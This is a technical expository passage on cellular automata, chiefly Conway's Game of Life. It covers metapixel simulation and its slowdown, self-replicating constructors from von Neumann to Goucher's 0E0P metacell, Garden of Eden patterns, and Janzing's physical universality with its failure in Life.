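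| Simulated cell | Present state | Live neighbours | Ships that return | Birth slot | Survival slot | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| middle of the row | on | 2 | 7 | empty | eater | on |
| either end of the row | on | 1 | 8 | empty | empty | off |
| directly above or below the middle | off | 3 | 6 | eater | eater | on |
| directly above or below an end | off | 2 | 7 | empty | eater | off |

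Finally, the metapixel updates its display. When the metapixel turns on, streams of spaceships enter the central area from two sides and destroy each other in the middle, so that the square looks bright from a distance. The display is only for human viewers. The spaceship on the border carries the metapixel's state to the neighbours, and it starts its circuit only if the metapixel is on.

### An off state made of empty space

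An off metapixel contains nearly as much machinery as one that is on, because it has to keep counting its live neighbours in case the count reaches three. Simulating a single glider on an otherwise dead grid therefore takes an infinite pattern, with off metapixels filling the rest of the plane. In practice people use a finite array, but then the simulated pattern can never grow past the array's edge.

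Goucher's 0E0P metacell solves this by having an off state with no live cells. An empty square contains nothing that could turn itself on, so neighbouring metacells have to build a new one there. *Fully self-directed replication* (Goucher, 2018) describes how this works. The simulated automaton has eight states, numbered 0 to 7, with 0 for empty space, and each cell has four neighbours. One cycle runs as follows.

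1. The metacell receives a signal from 1 to 7 from each neighbour that exists. An empty space counts as 0.
2. From the four signals $a, b, c, d$ it calculates $8^3a + 8^2b + 8c + d$ and looks up that entry in a table of 4,096. Signals of 3, 0, 0 and 5, for example, lead to entry 1,541. The entry is the metacell's new state.
3. If the new state is 0, the metacell destroys itself at once. Otherwise, it builds a daughter in each vacant space next to it, one after another.
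4. It sends its new state to all four neighbours and then destroys itself anyway.

The table can hold any rule in which an empty space surrounded by empty spaces stays empty. That leaves 4,095 free entries of three bits each, so there are $2^{12285}$ possible rules.

Goucher's demonstration starts with one metacell, which builds four daughters and destroys itself. The daughters then build nine more metacells, one in the vacated centre and eight around the outside, bringing the total to thirteen. The four daughters destroy themselves, as do the outer eight, which build nothing, and a single copy of the original remains in the centre. All thirteen metacells contain the same table, but the central one receives four signals and each of the outer eight receives only one or two, so they look up different entries.

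Any two-state rule with eight neighbours, including Life, can run on this eight-state automaton at half speed. A finite Life pattern then becomes a finite arrangement of 0E0P metacells on dead cells. A simulated glider would travel across the real grid as a gigantic spaceship, with new metacells forming at the front and old ones disappearing at the back. The metacell can also simulate itself. Because new metacells form as needed, an agent and its simulated surroundings no longer have to fill the plane to have room to grow, as they did with earlier metacells, but the real cells around them must still be dead.

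### How much slower the simulated grid runs

In a simulated grid of metapixels, influence can travel at most one metapixel per simulated step, or 2,048 real cells in 35,328 generations. In the real grid it can travel one cell per generation. Simulated signals are therefore at least

$$\frac{35{,}328}{2{,}048} = 17.25$$

times slower than the fastest real ones. The same ratio applies to gliders, so a simulated glider needs 69 generations to cover the distance that a real one covers in four.

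Better engineering could reduce the number of generations a metacell needs per simulated step, but the metacell's width sets a lower limit. Influence in Life sometimes spreads at the speed of light, one cell per generation, as in the collapse of Wainwright's array of blocks. If a metacell is $k$ cells wide, simulating that collapse means carrying the influence across $k$ real cells per simulated step, which takes at least $k$ generations. So no metacell for Life can make simulated signals travel faster than real ones, and a metapixel 2,048 cells wide needs at least 2,048 generations per step.

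Nesting multiplies the cost, because each cell of a metapixel can itself be a metapixel.

| Simulated cell | Width in real cells | Generations per simulated step | Slowdown of the fastest signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| metapixel | 2,048 | 35,328 | 17.25 |
| metapixel made of metapixels | 4,194,304 | 1,248,067,584 | about 298 |
| one level more | about 8.6 billion | about 44 trillion | about 5,130 |

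A home computer can run the second level. LifeWiki's *OTCA metapixel* reports that Goucher presented a blinker at this level in 2016, and that Golly can run the blinker's full period of 2,496,135,168 generations in about a day. The third level is impractical even with HashLife, according to *Life Universe* (2023), which explains the programming behind an animation of endlessly nested metapixels.

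The more flexible metacells are slower still. In the p1 megacell, simulated signals are at least 512 times slower than real ones. While building the 0E0P metacell, Goucher wrote in the forum thread *Sample metapatterns made of Calcyman's metacells* that he expected a period of $2^{34}$ or $2^{36}$ generations and a width equal to the square root of the period. Even the shorter period would make simulated signals at least 131,072 times slower. In June 2024, people in another thread, *Shrinking The 0E0P Metacell*, were discussing how to rebuild it so that Golly could run it more easily.

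The slowdown would not handicap an agent that deals only with its simulated surroundings, since those slow down by the same factor. It matters when the agent encounters something from outside the simulation. A real glider takes 8,192 generations to travel the width of a metapixel, so it could travel four widths before an agent made of metapixels completed one simulated step.

### Predicting the surroundings by simulating them

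An agent that could simulate its surroundings exactly would seem to have an ideal way of planning. It could try an action in the simulation, see what happens, and then decide. In Life, the simulation would use the exact rule that governs the agent's world.

But suppose the agent uses metapixels to predict the state of one nearby cell 100 generations from now. That state may depend on every cell within a distance of 100, a square of 201 by 201. The model needs 40,401 metapixels, covers a square more than 411,000 cells wide, and takes 3,532,800 generations to run, so the prediction comes about 3.5 million generations too late. Predicting less far ahead doesn't help, because each simulated generation takes 35,328 generations to compute.

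Metapixels are an inefficient way to do the calculation, and a dedicated computer in Life could probably be much more efficient. However, the agent also has to collect data about its surroundings. A cell 100 cells away can affect what happens at the agent's position 100 generations from now, and no signal from that cell can reach the agent any sooner. So unless the agent already knows what is out there, it can't in general predict exactly what will happen to it, however fast it computes.

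A complete model would also have to include the agent. Each simulated cell takes up more than four million real ones, so a finite agent has no room for a metapixel model of a region that contains the agent. Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy has the same problem.

All this rules out exact prediction by brute force, but not other kinds of prediction. An agent can work out without simulation that a glider on dead cells will be 25 cells further along its diagonal after 100 generations. Regular patterns allow much larger savings. The full set of metapixel animations in *Life Universe* would take up 138 tebibytes (about 150 million megabytes) uncompressed, but it compresses to about 4 mebibytes because most parts of a metapixel do the same thing in every cycle. A fresh random field has far less repetition. Ash is an intermediate case, since most of it stays put and an agent might do well by assuming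 that all of it will. However, small omissions in such approximations can have large effects. A model of Wainwright's array that left out the one added cell would predict perfect stability in the cases where the whole array collapsed.

### Where the simulated laws stop

Durand and Róka's equation holds for every simulated configuration $c$. At first sight, this looks like the robustness the earlier constructions lacked. If some Life pattern could keep working in almost any surroundings, a copy of it made of metapixels could keep working in almost any simulated surroundings, including random fields and ash.

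But the real surroundings in the equation are $f(c)$, which consist entirely of working metacells in perfect alignment. Such surroundings are extremely rare. *Life Universe* puts the number of working arrangements of a metapixel at $2^9 \times 2 \times 35{,}328$, or about 36 million, because its contents depend on the states of nine metapixels (itself and its neighbours), its own previous state and the time within the cycle. A square of 2,048 by 2,048 cells has $2^{4{,}194{,}304}$ possible arrangements. If a coin toss decided each cell, the chance of getting a working metapixel for even a single given neighbour of the agent would be about one in $2^{4{,}194{,}279}$, a number with more than a million digits.

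The definition that Cotler and colleagues use explicitly restricts the decoder to grids that meet certain local conditions. Any other grid has no simulated state, and the definition implies nothing about how that grid will evolve.

Damage to a metapixel can therefore change the laws of the simulated grid. If a stray glider destroys the eater in slot 3 of the birth column, the metapixel has no birth condition left, so once it goes off it stays off, whatever its neighbours do. The metapixels around it still follow Life's rule. If a stray glider instead hits one of the border beehives as a neighbour's glider would, the metapixel counts a live neighbour that doesn't exist. With either fault, the metapixel still simulates a cell that is on or off. If the damage stops its clock, it no longer simulates a cell. Some purpose-built automata can correct errors while simulating themselves, but the metapixel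 has no means of repair.

A metapixel picks up information from outside its own square, which the corridor agent never did. "Sensing" may be too strong a word for this, because the information arrives only if the neighbour has the same design and sends a glider to the right beehive at the right time. If the neighbouring square is empty apart from one ordinary block, no glider arrives, the beehive stays as it is, and the metapixel treats the square as off, just as it would if the block weren't there. The error could be more serious with the 0E0P metacell. A stray block sends no signal, so the metacell would presumably treat the space as vacant and start to build a daughter on top of the block.

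## Self-copying machines and the gap between computing and building

An agent in Life that moves, grows or repairs itself has to build things out of cells. Rendell's 2011 Turing machine builds only new stack cells and can't make a second Turing machine. The 0E0P metacell makes complete copies of itself, using a scheme older than Life. The mathematician John von Neumann worked it out between 1948 and 1953 for a cellular automaton of his own design.

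### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann's self-copying machine uses its plan twice. It first follows the plan as instructions for building a new body, and then duplicates the plan as data, symbol by symbol, without interpreting it. The copy therefore includes the plan, even though the plan describes only the body. If the plan had to describe itself too, that description would have to contain another, and so on without end.

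The body has three parts. A constructor, $A$, builds whatever a description specifies. A copier, $B$, duplicates any description. A controller, $C$, determines when $A$ and $B$ run and passes descriptions between them. Let $\Phi(A+B+C)$ be the description of all three. In the version given in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, $A$ and $B$ destroy the descriptions they use, so one cycle needs three copies.

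1. $C$ gives $\Phi(A+B+C)$ to $B$, which makes three copies and destroys the original.
2. $C$ gives the first copy to $A$, which builds a new $A+B+C$.
3. $C$ attaches the second copy to the new machine, so that it can reproduce too.
4. The parent keeps the third copy for its next offspring.

Living cells also use their DNA in two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. In *Who Needs Genomes?*, McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp credit von Neumann with anticipating what biologists later learned about DNA.

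Each cell in von Neumann's automaton has 29 possible states, and estimates of the machine's size range from 50,000 to 200,000 cells. A tape unit reads the description, and a constructing unit moves an arm over the blank grid and sets its cells. The arm places only inactive cells, so a half-finished copy can't start running. In 1968 E. F. Codd designed a similar machine that needs only eight states. According to *Fully self-directed replication*, Tim Hutton was the first to build it, in 2010, with slight corrections, and by one estimate a simulation would take 1,000 years to complete a single copy.

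Self-copying can be simpler than this. Under Edward Fredkin's XOR rule every pattern makes copies of itself, including a photograph, but the copying comes from the rule and not from anything in the pattern. Christopher Langton's 86-cell loop is more interesting because a string of instructions circulates inside it. The parent executes the string four times, once for each side of the daughter, and then copies it into the daughter. The loop therefore uses its description in the same two ways as von Neumann's machine, as instructions to execute and as data to copy, but it is much smaller, isn't a universal computer and can build only loops.

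### Building with gliders

Life has no states reserved for construction, so its builders use collisions. The usual technique is the *slow salvo*, a series of gliders that travel in the same direction towards a simple target such as a block. The first glider turns the target into another small object, the second hits that object, and so on until the desired pattern is left. *New Wrinkles in the Slow-Salvo Construction Game* (2014), a history of the technique, gives many such recipes, including some that recreate the target in a new place and others that send out a glider at right angles. One of Nick Gotts's early recipes used 53 gliders to make a switch engine, a moving pattern that lays an endless trail of blocks.

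The salvo is "slow" because the debris from each collision has to settle before the next glider arrives. The gaps between gliders can then be lengthened without changing the result, so the machine that fires them can take any amount of time to compute the next one. If the debris includes a blinker at some stage, the extra delay must be an even number of generations, because a blinker alternates between two orientations.

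This tolerance applies only to timing. If a glider flies in the wrong lane, or the target isn't the one the recipe assumes, the collision leaves the wrong object and the later gliders hit that instead. A slow salvo includes no step that inspects the result, so a builder that uses one won't detect the mistake unless it has a separate way of sensing its work.

### From Conway's blueprint to working replicators

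Shortly after Gosper found the glider gun in 1970, Conway proved that Life supports universal construction, but *Winning Ways* printed only an outline of the proof, in 1982. Nobody has built the machine it describes. Long flotillas of gliders would hit a distant object, or another flotilla coming the other way, and gradually turn it into circuitry. The new circuitry would eventually calculate how to build copies of the original flotillas.

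Paul Chapman completed a prototype constructor in 2004. It reads a recipe from a fixed tape and fires the corresponding slow salvo, so in principle it could build anything that gliders can build, including itself. But it cannot copy its tape. In practice, people programmed it to build one eater and, after a small modification, an endless line of eaters. In 2009 Adam Goucher combined it with a universal computer that has three infinite tapes, for the program, the data and a set of markers. The result could in theory compute anything and build anything that gliders can build, but nobody programmed it to build even a line of eaters. Even after a machine is proved able to build something, writing the recipe evidently takes a lot of work.

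Andrew Wade's Gemini, published in May 2010, is a spaceship that travels across the grid by building a complete new body further along and destroying the old one. Its two construction arms fire slow salvos at right angles to each other, with each glider in one salvo timed to match a partner in the other. Gemini never copies its instructions, because each new body reuses the same gliders, which travel in twelve channels. In von Neumann's terms, it has a constructor and a controller but no copier, so there is never more than one Gemini, and an agent built this way would move without reproducing.

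Dave Greene's propagator of 2013 copies its own tape. It uses only one construction arm, and it showed that a single slow salvo can build anything that two arms can. Each machine produces just one offspring, so only the newest machine in the line can reproduce, and people disagree about whether that counts as true self-replication. That doubt doesn't apply to Goucher's 0E0P metacell of 2018, which can build up to four daughters and was the first replicator in Life whose number of copies able to reproduce can grow without limit.

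Construction arms have also become much simpler. In December 2015 Simon Ekström proved that one lane of gliders is enough for universal construction, even when the gliders are at least 90 generations apart. In June 2017 this technique led to a self-constructing spaceship with only 19 still lifes in each arm. However, simpler circuitry generally needs a longer recipe. The 0E0P metacell, by contrast, is so large that Golly can't run a complete cycle in any reasonable time, and each frame of Goucher's video took an hour to compute.

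### A universal computer that can't copy itself

Turing universality doesn't guarantee self-replication. Cotler and colleagues prove this by constructing an automaton that is Turing universal but can't support even a very weak form of it. A universal computer can certainly produce a full description of itself, since every general-purpose programming language has *quines*, programs that print their own source code, but that doesn't guarantee that it can build a copy of itself.

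Their condition defines a copy as a bounded region that passes through a fixed sequence of at least two different patterns. Rotated and reflected copies count, as do copies that start at a different point in the sequence. The starting configuration must be a simple repeating background outside a finite region. The automaton meets the condition if, from some such configuration, there are times $n_1 < n_2 < n_3 < \cdots$ at which the grid contains exactly $k_1 < k_2 < k_3 < \cdots$ copies. Requiring an exact finite number rules out a background filled with copies from the start, and requiring at least two patterns rules out a static pattern that only spreads.

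This condition is easy to meet. A Gosper gun meets it, with gliders as the copies, even though no glider makes another glider. Cotler and colleagues offer the condition only as a necessary one, and its weakness makes their negative result stronger.

The counterexample is one-dimensional. Each cell holds a symbol and may also hold an arrow and a Turing-machine head. The heads read and write as usual, and a head that moves off a cell leaves an arrow there showing which way it went. Two extra rules keep the heads apart:

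- Heads on neighbouring cells halt.
- A head halts if it is about to move left into a cell with a left arrow, or right into a cell with a right arrow.

A head on its own never breaks the arrow rule. If it is to the right of a cell it has visited, it must have left that cell by moving right, so the arrow there points right and the head may go back. But another head's trail can block it. Suppose one head starts at cell 0 and moves left, leaving a left arrow. A second head coming from the right would break the rule by moving into cell 0, so it halts at cell 1.

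A single head on a fresh tape can therefore carry out any computation. But no rule creates a new head, and changes happen only where there is a head. In one step a head can alter at most two cells, the one it leaves and the one it enters. With $N$ heads, at most $2N$ separate regions can change at once, so there can never be more than $2N$ active copies of anything.

The number of copies a replicator can make is still bounded if the background already contains infinitely many heads. Cotler and colleagues prove that each head stays between the starting positions of its two neighbours. If heads start at cells 0, 10 and 25, for example, the middle one can never leave cells 1 to 24. A replicator therefore can't make more copies by using heads from further and further away.

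The automaton can run a quine, a program that writes out its own text. The tape then contains two copies of the program, but there is still only one head to read them. Self-copying programs on ordinary computers don't have this problem because someone else has supplied the machinery. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, for example, programs copy themselves and evolve while competing for memory and processor time. Tierra's virtual machine provides the operations that allocate memory and divide parent from offspring, so the programs only have to copy their own code.

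The non-talking heads, as Cotler and colleagues call them, are an artificial case, designed to fail. Cotler and colleagues accept that most natural examples, including Life, support both universal computation and self-replication. But the inference from "can compute anything" to "can copy itself" needs to hold for every automaton, so one exception is enough to break it. A claim that an automaton supports self-copying must therefore rest on some further fact about that automaton.

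### Life's place in the ranking

Cotler and colleagues put three classes of automata in order:

$$\text{intrinsically universal} \subsetneq \text{has universal self-replicators} \subsetneq \text{Turing universal}$$

A universal self-replicator is a machine that can copy itself and also carry out any computation. Every intrinsically universal automaton supports one, because it can simulate von Neumann's automaton cell by cell, together with the self-replicator in it. Any automaton that supports a universal self-replicator is Turing universal, but the non-talking heads prove that some Turing-universal automata don't support one.

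They show that the first inclusion is also strict by using reversible automata, in which every configuration has exactly one predecessor. Tommaso Toffoli had shown that a reversible automaton with one extra dimension can simulate any given automaton, including von Neumann's, so some reversible automata have universal self-replicators. But no reversible automaton is intrinsically universal, because none can simulate an automaton of its own dimension that turns the entire grid blank in a single step. If one could, it could be started from the encoding of a repeating pattern that isn't blank. A repeating grid has only finitely many possible configurations, and a reversible automaton never merges two of them, so it must eventually return to its starting configuration. The decoder would then give back the original pattern, when the simulated grid should have stayed blank.

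Toffoli's method adds a dimension, so a two-dimensional reversible example has to start from a one-dimensional self-replicator. Cotler and colleagues obtain one by altering von Neumann's machine so that it builds its copy at its own height. The machine and all its descendants then fit in a strip 2,000 cells high, and each column of the strip can be treated as a single cell with $29^{2000}$ possible states.

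Non-trivial self-replication still has no exact definition, so the first inclusion in the ranking rests on the stipulation that any good definition will count a simulated self-replicator as a real one. The second inclusion is strict even without this stipulation, because the non-talking heads fail a condition that any reasonable definition would include.

Life belongs to all three classes. Its Turing universality alone doesn't imply that it has a self-replicator. Durand and Róka's theorem that Life is intrinsically universal does imply one, but the parent and offspring would consist of metacells, on a plane that metacells already cover. The evidence for self-replication on a grid of dead cells is the machines that Greene and Goucher designed. So even if an agent program $\pi$ can run in Life and produce an output that means "repair the left wall", that output has no effect without a construction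 arm and a recipe for the wall.

### Crowded surroundings and evolution

The builders in Life all build on dead cells. A stray block at the building site changes the collisions they build with, and clearing the site first is a separate task. Replicators can also block each other. A Langton loop with no free space around it stops and becomes a static pattern, so only the loops around the edge of a colony go on reproducing.

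Cotler and colleagues leave these difficulties to later work. They ask whether a replicator can keep replicating after changes to its starting state or environment, since real organisms have to deal with external objects. They also ask what happens if the update rule sometimes makes errors. They argue that the organism should correct these errors itself, because running a replicator on a grid that corrects errors everywhere would show only that the grid is robust.

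In *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, Yin (2026) tested all 262,144 Life-like rules for simple replicators and found that some pattern multiplied in 20,152 of them (7.69%). Life was one of these, though the test is loose enough that it may have detected only blocks and blinkers accumulating in ash. In a stricter test, Yin placed a replicating pattern alone on an empty grid and tried single-cell deletions. Yin estimates that 1.56% of the rules have a replicator that stops replicating after at least half of these deletions. One example is in HighLife, which adds to Life the rule that a dead cell with six live neighbours also comes alive. A seed there grew from one component to eight, but remained a single component when one cell was missing.

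Yin tests whether a pattern's structure matters for its replication by checking whether deletions stop it from replicating. A replicator that survived most deletions would fail this test, so the 1.56% figure does not measure how common robust replicators are.

Fragility is a particular problem for von Neumann's goal. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he was interested in self-reproduction because machines that reproduced might evolve, and so become complex enough to solve difficult scientific and engineering problems. He therefore required that offspring be able to inherit mutations, which the separate description makes possible. Suppose $\Phi$ also describes a device $D$ that plays no part in reproduction. A copying error in that part of $\Phi$ gives the daughter a different $D$, and $B$ passes the error on to all the daughter's descendants. But an error in the description of $A$, $B$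 or $C$ will usually leave the daughter unable to reproduce.

Barry McMullin has objected that von Neumann's machine is too fragile to evolve. The design seems open to this objection, because evolution needs a population sharing a grid, while von Neumann's constructing arm needs a blank area to work in. McMullin and colleagues also question what specific benefits a separate description brings. Ibáñez and colleagues designed loops that reproduce without one, by inspecting their own bodies.

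Hiroki Sayama's evoloops, a later kind of loop, can evolve, and *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) reviews the 25 years of work since they appeared. So self-copying machines in a cellular automaton aren't always too fragile to evolve. But the loops are much simpler than von Neumann's machine, and they run under rules that people wrote for them.

For Life itself there is only speculation. By 1992 Rich Schroeppel and others had worked out what probably happens on an infinite grid where live cells are extremely rare at the start. Blocks and blinkers soon dominate, because each can form from just three live cells close together. Occasionally a glider hits one of them, which sometimes sets off a chain reaction that releases more gliders. Schroeppel showed that such chains would eventually produce arbitrarily long salvos, and he conjectured that one of them, aimed at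 a distant block, would be a replicator. Even if he was right, the replicator would appear on an almost empty grid, and it might not survive its first collision with a blinker.

### Patterns that nothing can build

A universal constructor in Life can build anything that colliding gliders can build, but that excludes some patterns. An *orphan* is a finite pattern that no earlier arrangement of cells can produce, so it can exist only at generation 0, if someone puts it there. R. Banks showed in 1971 that orphans exist. *Gardens of Eden in the Game of Life* (Salo and Törmä, 2019) studies the corresponding grids, which have no predecessor, and shows that an algorithm can recognise all those with finitely many live cells.

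However, recognising orphans may take a very long time. Salo and Törmä (2023) prove in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* that the problem is coNP-complete. If a pattern has a predecessor, running that predecessor for one generation confirms it. No efficient general method is known for showing that a pattern has no predecessor, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

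Being unable to build orphans matters little to an engineer, because an orphan could never be a lasting part of a machine. It always vanishes after one generation, since if it were still there at generation 1, it would have a predecessor.

A still life that nothing can build is more surprising. Conway asked whether there is a still life whose only predecessor is itself, ignoring any debris that fades away at a distance. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, answer one version of his question. They found a still life containing a patch that measures 22 cells by 28, with eight cells missing from each corner. (Oscar Cunningham worked out that a still life containing the patch needs at least 306 live cells.) If a grid contains this patch, then the grid one generation earlier contained the same patch in the same place. Repeating this argument back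 to generation 0 shows that the patch must have been there from the start, so no salvo can make it.

Their result doesn't apply to the rest of the still life, which may have looked different a generation earlier. It is still an open problem whether any still life forces all its live cells in this way.

A single glider can destroy the patch, and then nothing can restore it. An agent that depended on such a patch could neither repair it nor give one to its offspring. Designers can avoid this problem by using only parts that gliders can build, as the self-constructing machines do.

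Although the patch is fragile, Salo and Törmä use it to build a barrier. They arrange overlapping copies in a ring at least 22 cells thick, and no influence can cross the ring without permanently destroying part of it. If the ring is still intact after a million generations, whatever is inside has run undisturbed for all of them, even if an adversary chose every cell outside. Salo and Törmä know of no earlier method of running unlimited computations in Life that doesn't need the rest of the grid to be empty or at least not interfere. The ring removes that condition for computations in a finite region, but only if it survives, which isn't guaranteed. Influence can't get out either, so a computer inside is as cut off from the rest of the grid as the corridor agent was, and it can't send out even one glider without permanently breaking the ring.

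## Theorems on controlling an arbitrary region

All the machines that build things in Life start from dead cells. An agent in surroundings that nobody chose would also have to act on cells it did not arrange, for example by examining a piece of ash or clearing it away. A universal computer may be unable to do either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this the "egghead" problem in his 2014 blog post *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*. He imagines a universe of computers that can search for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture but can't build a shelter, or even learn whether they need one.

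*Physical universality* is meant to exclude such a universe. An automaton has this property if, for every finite region and every transformation of the region's contents, some arrangement of the cells outside carries out the transformation. Janzing (2010) proposed it in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?* because he wanted a theory of control in which the controller is the same kind of thing as the system it controls. In his example, a physicist uses a computer and a laser to change the state of a few ions. The laser, the computer and its program together are one possible state of the space around the ions. In an automaton, building the equipment and programming it both mean choosing the initial states of the cells outside the region.

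### Three definitions of control

Let $R$ be a finite region, $c$ a pattern in it and $e$ a setting of all the cells outside it. After the automaton runs for $t$ steps from this start, $R$ contains the pattern $F^{t}(e,c)|_R$. Janzing gives three definitions of control, in increasing order of difficulty.

*Conditional state preparation* requires that for every $R$ and every pair of patterns $c_i$ and $c_f$ there are some $e$ and $t$ with

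$$F^{t}(e,c_i)|_R = c_f.$$

The designer knows what the region contains and can build a different machine for each case. If $R$ is a three-by-three square and the goal is a blinker, the 512 possible starting patterns may need 512 different machines. Janzing considers this too weak, because inspecting the region and choosing a suitable machine are also physical processes that the automaton should be able to carry out.

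*Unconditional state preparation* requires a single machine that works for every starting pattern. For every $R$ and $c_f$ there must be some $e$ and $t$ with

$$F^{t}(e,c)|_R = c_f \quad \text{for every } c.$$

Janzing points out that an automaton can do this just by shifting every state one cell to the right at each step. To put a blinker in $R$, the designer places one ten cells to the left and waits ten steps. By then the old contents of $R$, whatever they were, have moved out on the right, so preparing a state is easy in this automaton.

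Janzing's third definition makes the result depend on the old contents. For every $R$ and every one-to-one map $g$ from the patterns of $R$ onto themselves, there must be some $e$ and $t$ with

$$F^{t}(e,c)|_R = g(c) \quad \text{for every } c.$$

For example, $g$ might turn every live cell dead and every dead cell live. The shift can't do this, since it only moves states and never changes one in response to another. An automaton that meets this third definition is called physically universal. Requiring $g$ to be one-to-one loses no generality, because a one-to-one map on a larger region can carry out any function on a smaller one.

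The definition covers sensing as well as acting. Suppose $R$ contains an unknown object and a blank patch that serves as a measuring device. One of the permitted maps changes the patch according to what the object is and leaves the object unchanged.

### Particles that scatter and return

Janzing left open whether any cellular automaton is physically universal. Schaeffer (2014), in *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, constructed one in two dimensions. Its live cells behave like particles that move diagonally, one cell per step. The rule acts on two-by-two blocks, and the division into blocks shifts diagonally by one cell between steps. Particles pass through each other unless exactly three meet in a block. In that case, the two moving head-on continue, and the third, which arrives at right angles to them, turns back.

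Particles from any finite region soon scatter under this rule. Schaeffer proves that if a square $2n$ cells wide lies in empty space, it will be empty after $2n$ steps, and its former contents will be moving away in four groups, one in each diagonal direction. A square ten cells wide empties in ten steps, and each group has 25 places that may or may not hold a particle. Because the rule is reversible, those 100 places contain enough information to reconstruct the original pattern, so the machine doesn't have to probe the region.

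The machine is made of more particles, which the designer places outside the region so that each arrives where it is needed at the right time. It works in four stages.

1. The contents of the region escape in the four groups.
2. The machine's particles intercept them and redirect the information into a single column moving northeast.
3. Further particles compute with the column. They work backwards to the original pattern, apply the desired function, and work out which four groups would have to meet to form the result.
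4. The machine sends those four groups into the region, where they meet and form the result.

The three-particle collision is enough for all the computing, because it can be used to build NOR gates, and a circuit of NOR gates can compute any function. The NOR of two places in the column is 1 only if both are empty. To compute it, a test particle crosses the column heading southeast. As it passes the first place, a helper particle arrives from the other side. If the place holds a particle, three particles meet and the test particle turns back. Otherwise only two meet, and the test particle continues to the second place, where another helper repeats the test. If the test particle gets past both places, it meets an oncoming particle head-on, and their meeting sends a third particle back into an empty slot in the column, which then represents 1. If the test particle never arrives, the third particle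 flies on and the slot stays empty.

Schaeffer estimates that the whole process takes about 50,000 steps for a ten-by-ten square, even when the function itself is simple.

A one-dimensional version is harder because particles can't go around each other. Salo and Törmä (2015), in *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, solved this by giving particles two speeds in each direction. A cell can hold at most one particle of each of the four kinds, giving 16 possible states. When two fast particles share a cell, any slow particle there reverses direction, and two slow particles likewise reverse a fast one. The contents of a region again scatter, and the machine collects them, computes with them and reassembles them.

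Salo and Törmä stress that the machine's cells are no different from the cells it acts on. A larger machine can therefore take the machine apart and rebuild it as something else.

### Sealed boxes

Turing universality does not guarantee this kind of control, even in a reversible automaton. Aaronson supposes that the automaton allows walls that no signal can cross. If the region contains a hollow box made of such walls, no machine outside can detect whether a particle is bouncing around inside, however much the machine can compute.

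Norman Margolus's billiard-ball automaton is reversible and can simulate any logic circuit, but it allows walls like this, which nothing can move or destroy. Schaeffer's automaton differs from it only in what happens when two particles meet at right angles. A small change to the rule can therefore determine whether the automaton is physically universal.

Janzing and Wocjan (2018), in *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?*, give a simpler example by adding a third state, the brick, to Life. A brick never changes, and its neighbours treat it as a dead cell. Sixteen bricks around the three-by-three square that a blinker uses protect the blinker forever, whatever is on the rest of the grid. Life with bricks is still Turing universal, because ordinary Life patterns run as before on a grid without bricks, but no machine outside the bricks can change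 the blinker.

Physical universality doesn't guarantee Turing universality either. In Schaeffer's automaton, any finite set of particles soon stops colliding. Aaronson points out that a finite machine there can therefore evaluate any given circuit but can't carry on an open-ended computation. Schaeffer also argues that a physically universal automaton must be reversible. If so, it can't be intrinsically universal, since no reversible automaton is.

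### Why Life is not physically universal

Life fails all three of Janzing's definitions. It fails the third because it destroys information before anything outside can respond to it. Take a five-by-five region that is dead except perhaps for its centre cell. If the centre is live, it has no live neighbours and dies, while each cell next to it has only one live neighbour and stays dead. After one generation, the entire grid is the same as if the centre had been dead from the start. A one-to-one map must give these two starting patterns different results, so no surroundings can carry out any such map on this region except the one that changes nothing, which holds trivially at generation 0.

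The two weaker definitions fail because of orphans, which are patterns with no predecessor. If $c_f$ is an orphan, no machine can set a region to $c_f$, even if the designer knows exactly what the region contained before.

The vanishing cell also explains why orphans must exist. Divide a large square into $m^2$ tiles of five by five cells. Each tile has $2^{25}$ possible patterns, but the empty tile and the tile with a lone live centre always lead to the same next generation. The tiles can therefore produce at most $(2^{25}-1)^{m^2}$ different results. These results appear in the square without its outermost cells, which has $(5m-2)^2$ cells and so $2^{(5m-2)^2}$ possible patterns. Once $m$ exceeds about 465 million,

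$$(2^{25}-1)^{m^2} < 2^{(5m-2)^2},$$

so there are more patterns than results, and some patterns have no predecessor. Known orphans are far smaller than this crude count requires. The general principle is the Garden of Eden theorem, which D. Eppstein cites in a comment on Aaronson's post. An automaton has orphans exactly when it has two different finite patterns that can replace each other anywhere without affecting the future.

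### Weaker kinds of control in Life

An engineer might ask only for patterns that could occur in a world that has been running for a long time. This rules out more than orphans, because Salo and Törmä proved in 2022 that for every $n$ some configuration can occur at generation $n$ but no later. The patterns that remain are those in Life's *limit set*, the set of configurations that can occur at arbitrarily late times.

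Conditional state preparation fails even for these patterns. Salo and Törmä (2020) explain in *A Physically Universal Turing Machine* that conditional state preparation corresponds to a property called topological transitivity, and their 2022 paper proves that Life lacks this property on its limit set. For example, the 22 by 28 patch described earlier can occur arbitrarily late, as part of a still life, but no surroundings can turn an empty region into it.

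Some patterns also exclude each other. Gan, Li and Zhu (2026), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, prove that there are two finite patterns that each occur in the limit set but never in the same configuration, at any distance. Each pattern requires a regular lane of cells in its past, and the lane is longer the further back one looks. Far enough back, the two lanes would cross and require different states for the same cell. For any given spacing, a grid that has run long enough can't contain both patterns at that spacing, whatever machines are on it.

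Designers can't always tell which targets are out of reach. Salo and Törmä showed in 2023 that no algorithm can decide, for every pattern that repeats across the whole grid, whether it has a predecessor.

A designer can still build with gliders on dead cells, and also has some control over very small regions whatever they contain. If all twelve cells around a two-by-two square are live, the square will be empty one generation later whatever it contained, because each of its cells had at least five live neighbours. No published theorem seems to show how to empty a region of arbitrary size regardless of its contents, and experiments on clearing ash can only test particular cases.

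### Whether a Life pattern can withstand any surroundings

If a finite Life pattern could survive whatever surrounded it, an agent could use it as armour, and no machine could clear a region that contained it.

Such a pattern could not keep its whole border intact. The corner cell of any rectangle has three neighbours inside the rectangle and five outside. If the corner is live, making all five outside neighbours live will kill it. If it is dead, the right number of live outside neighbours will bring its total to three and make it live. An opponent who chooses the surroundings can therefore always change a corner in one generation, so at best some inner part could be safe.

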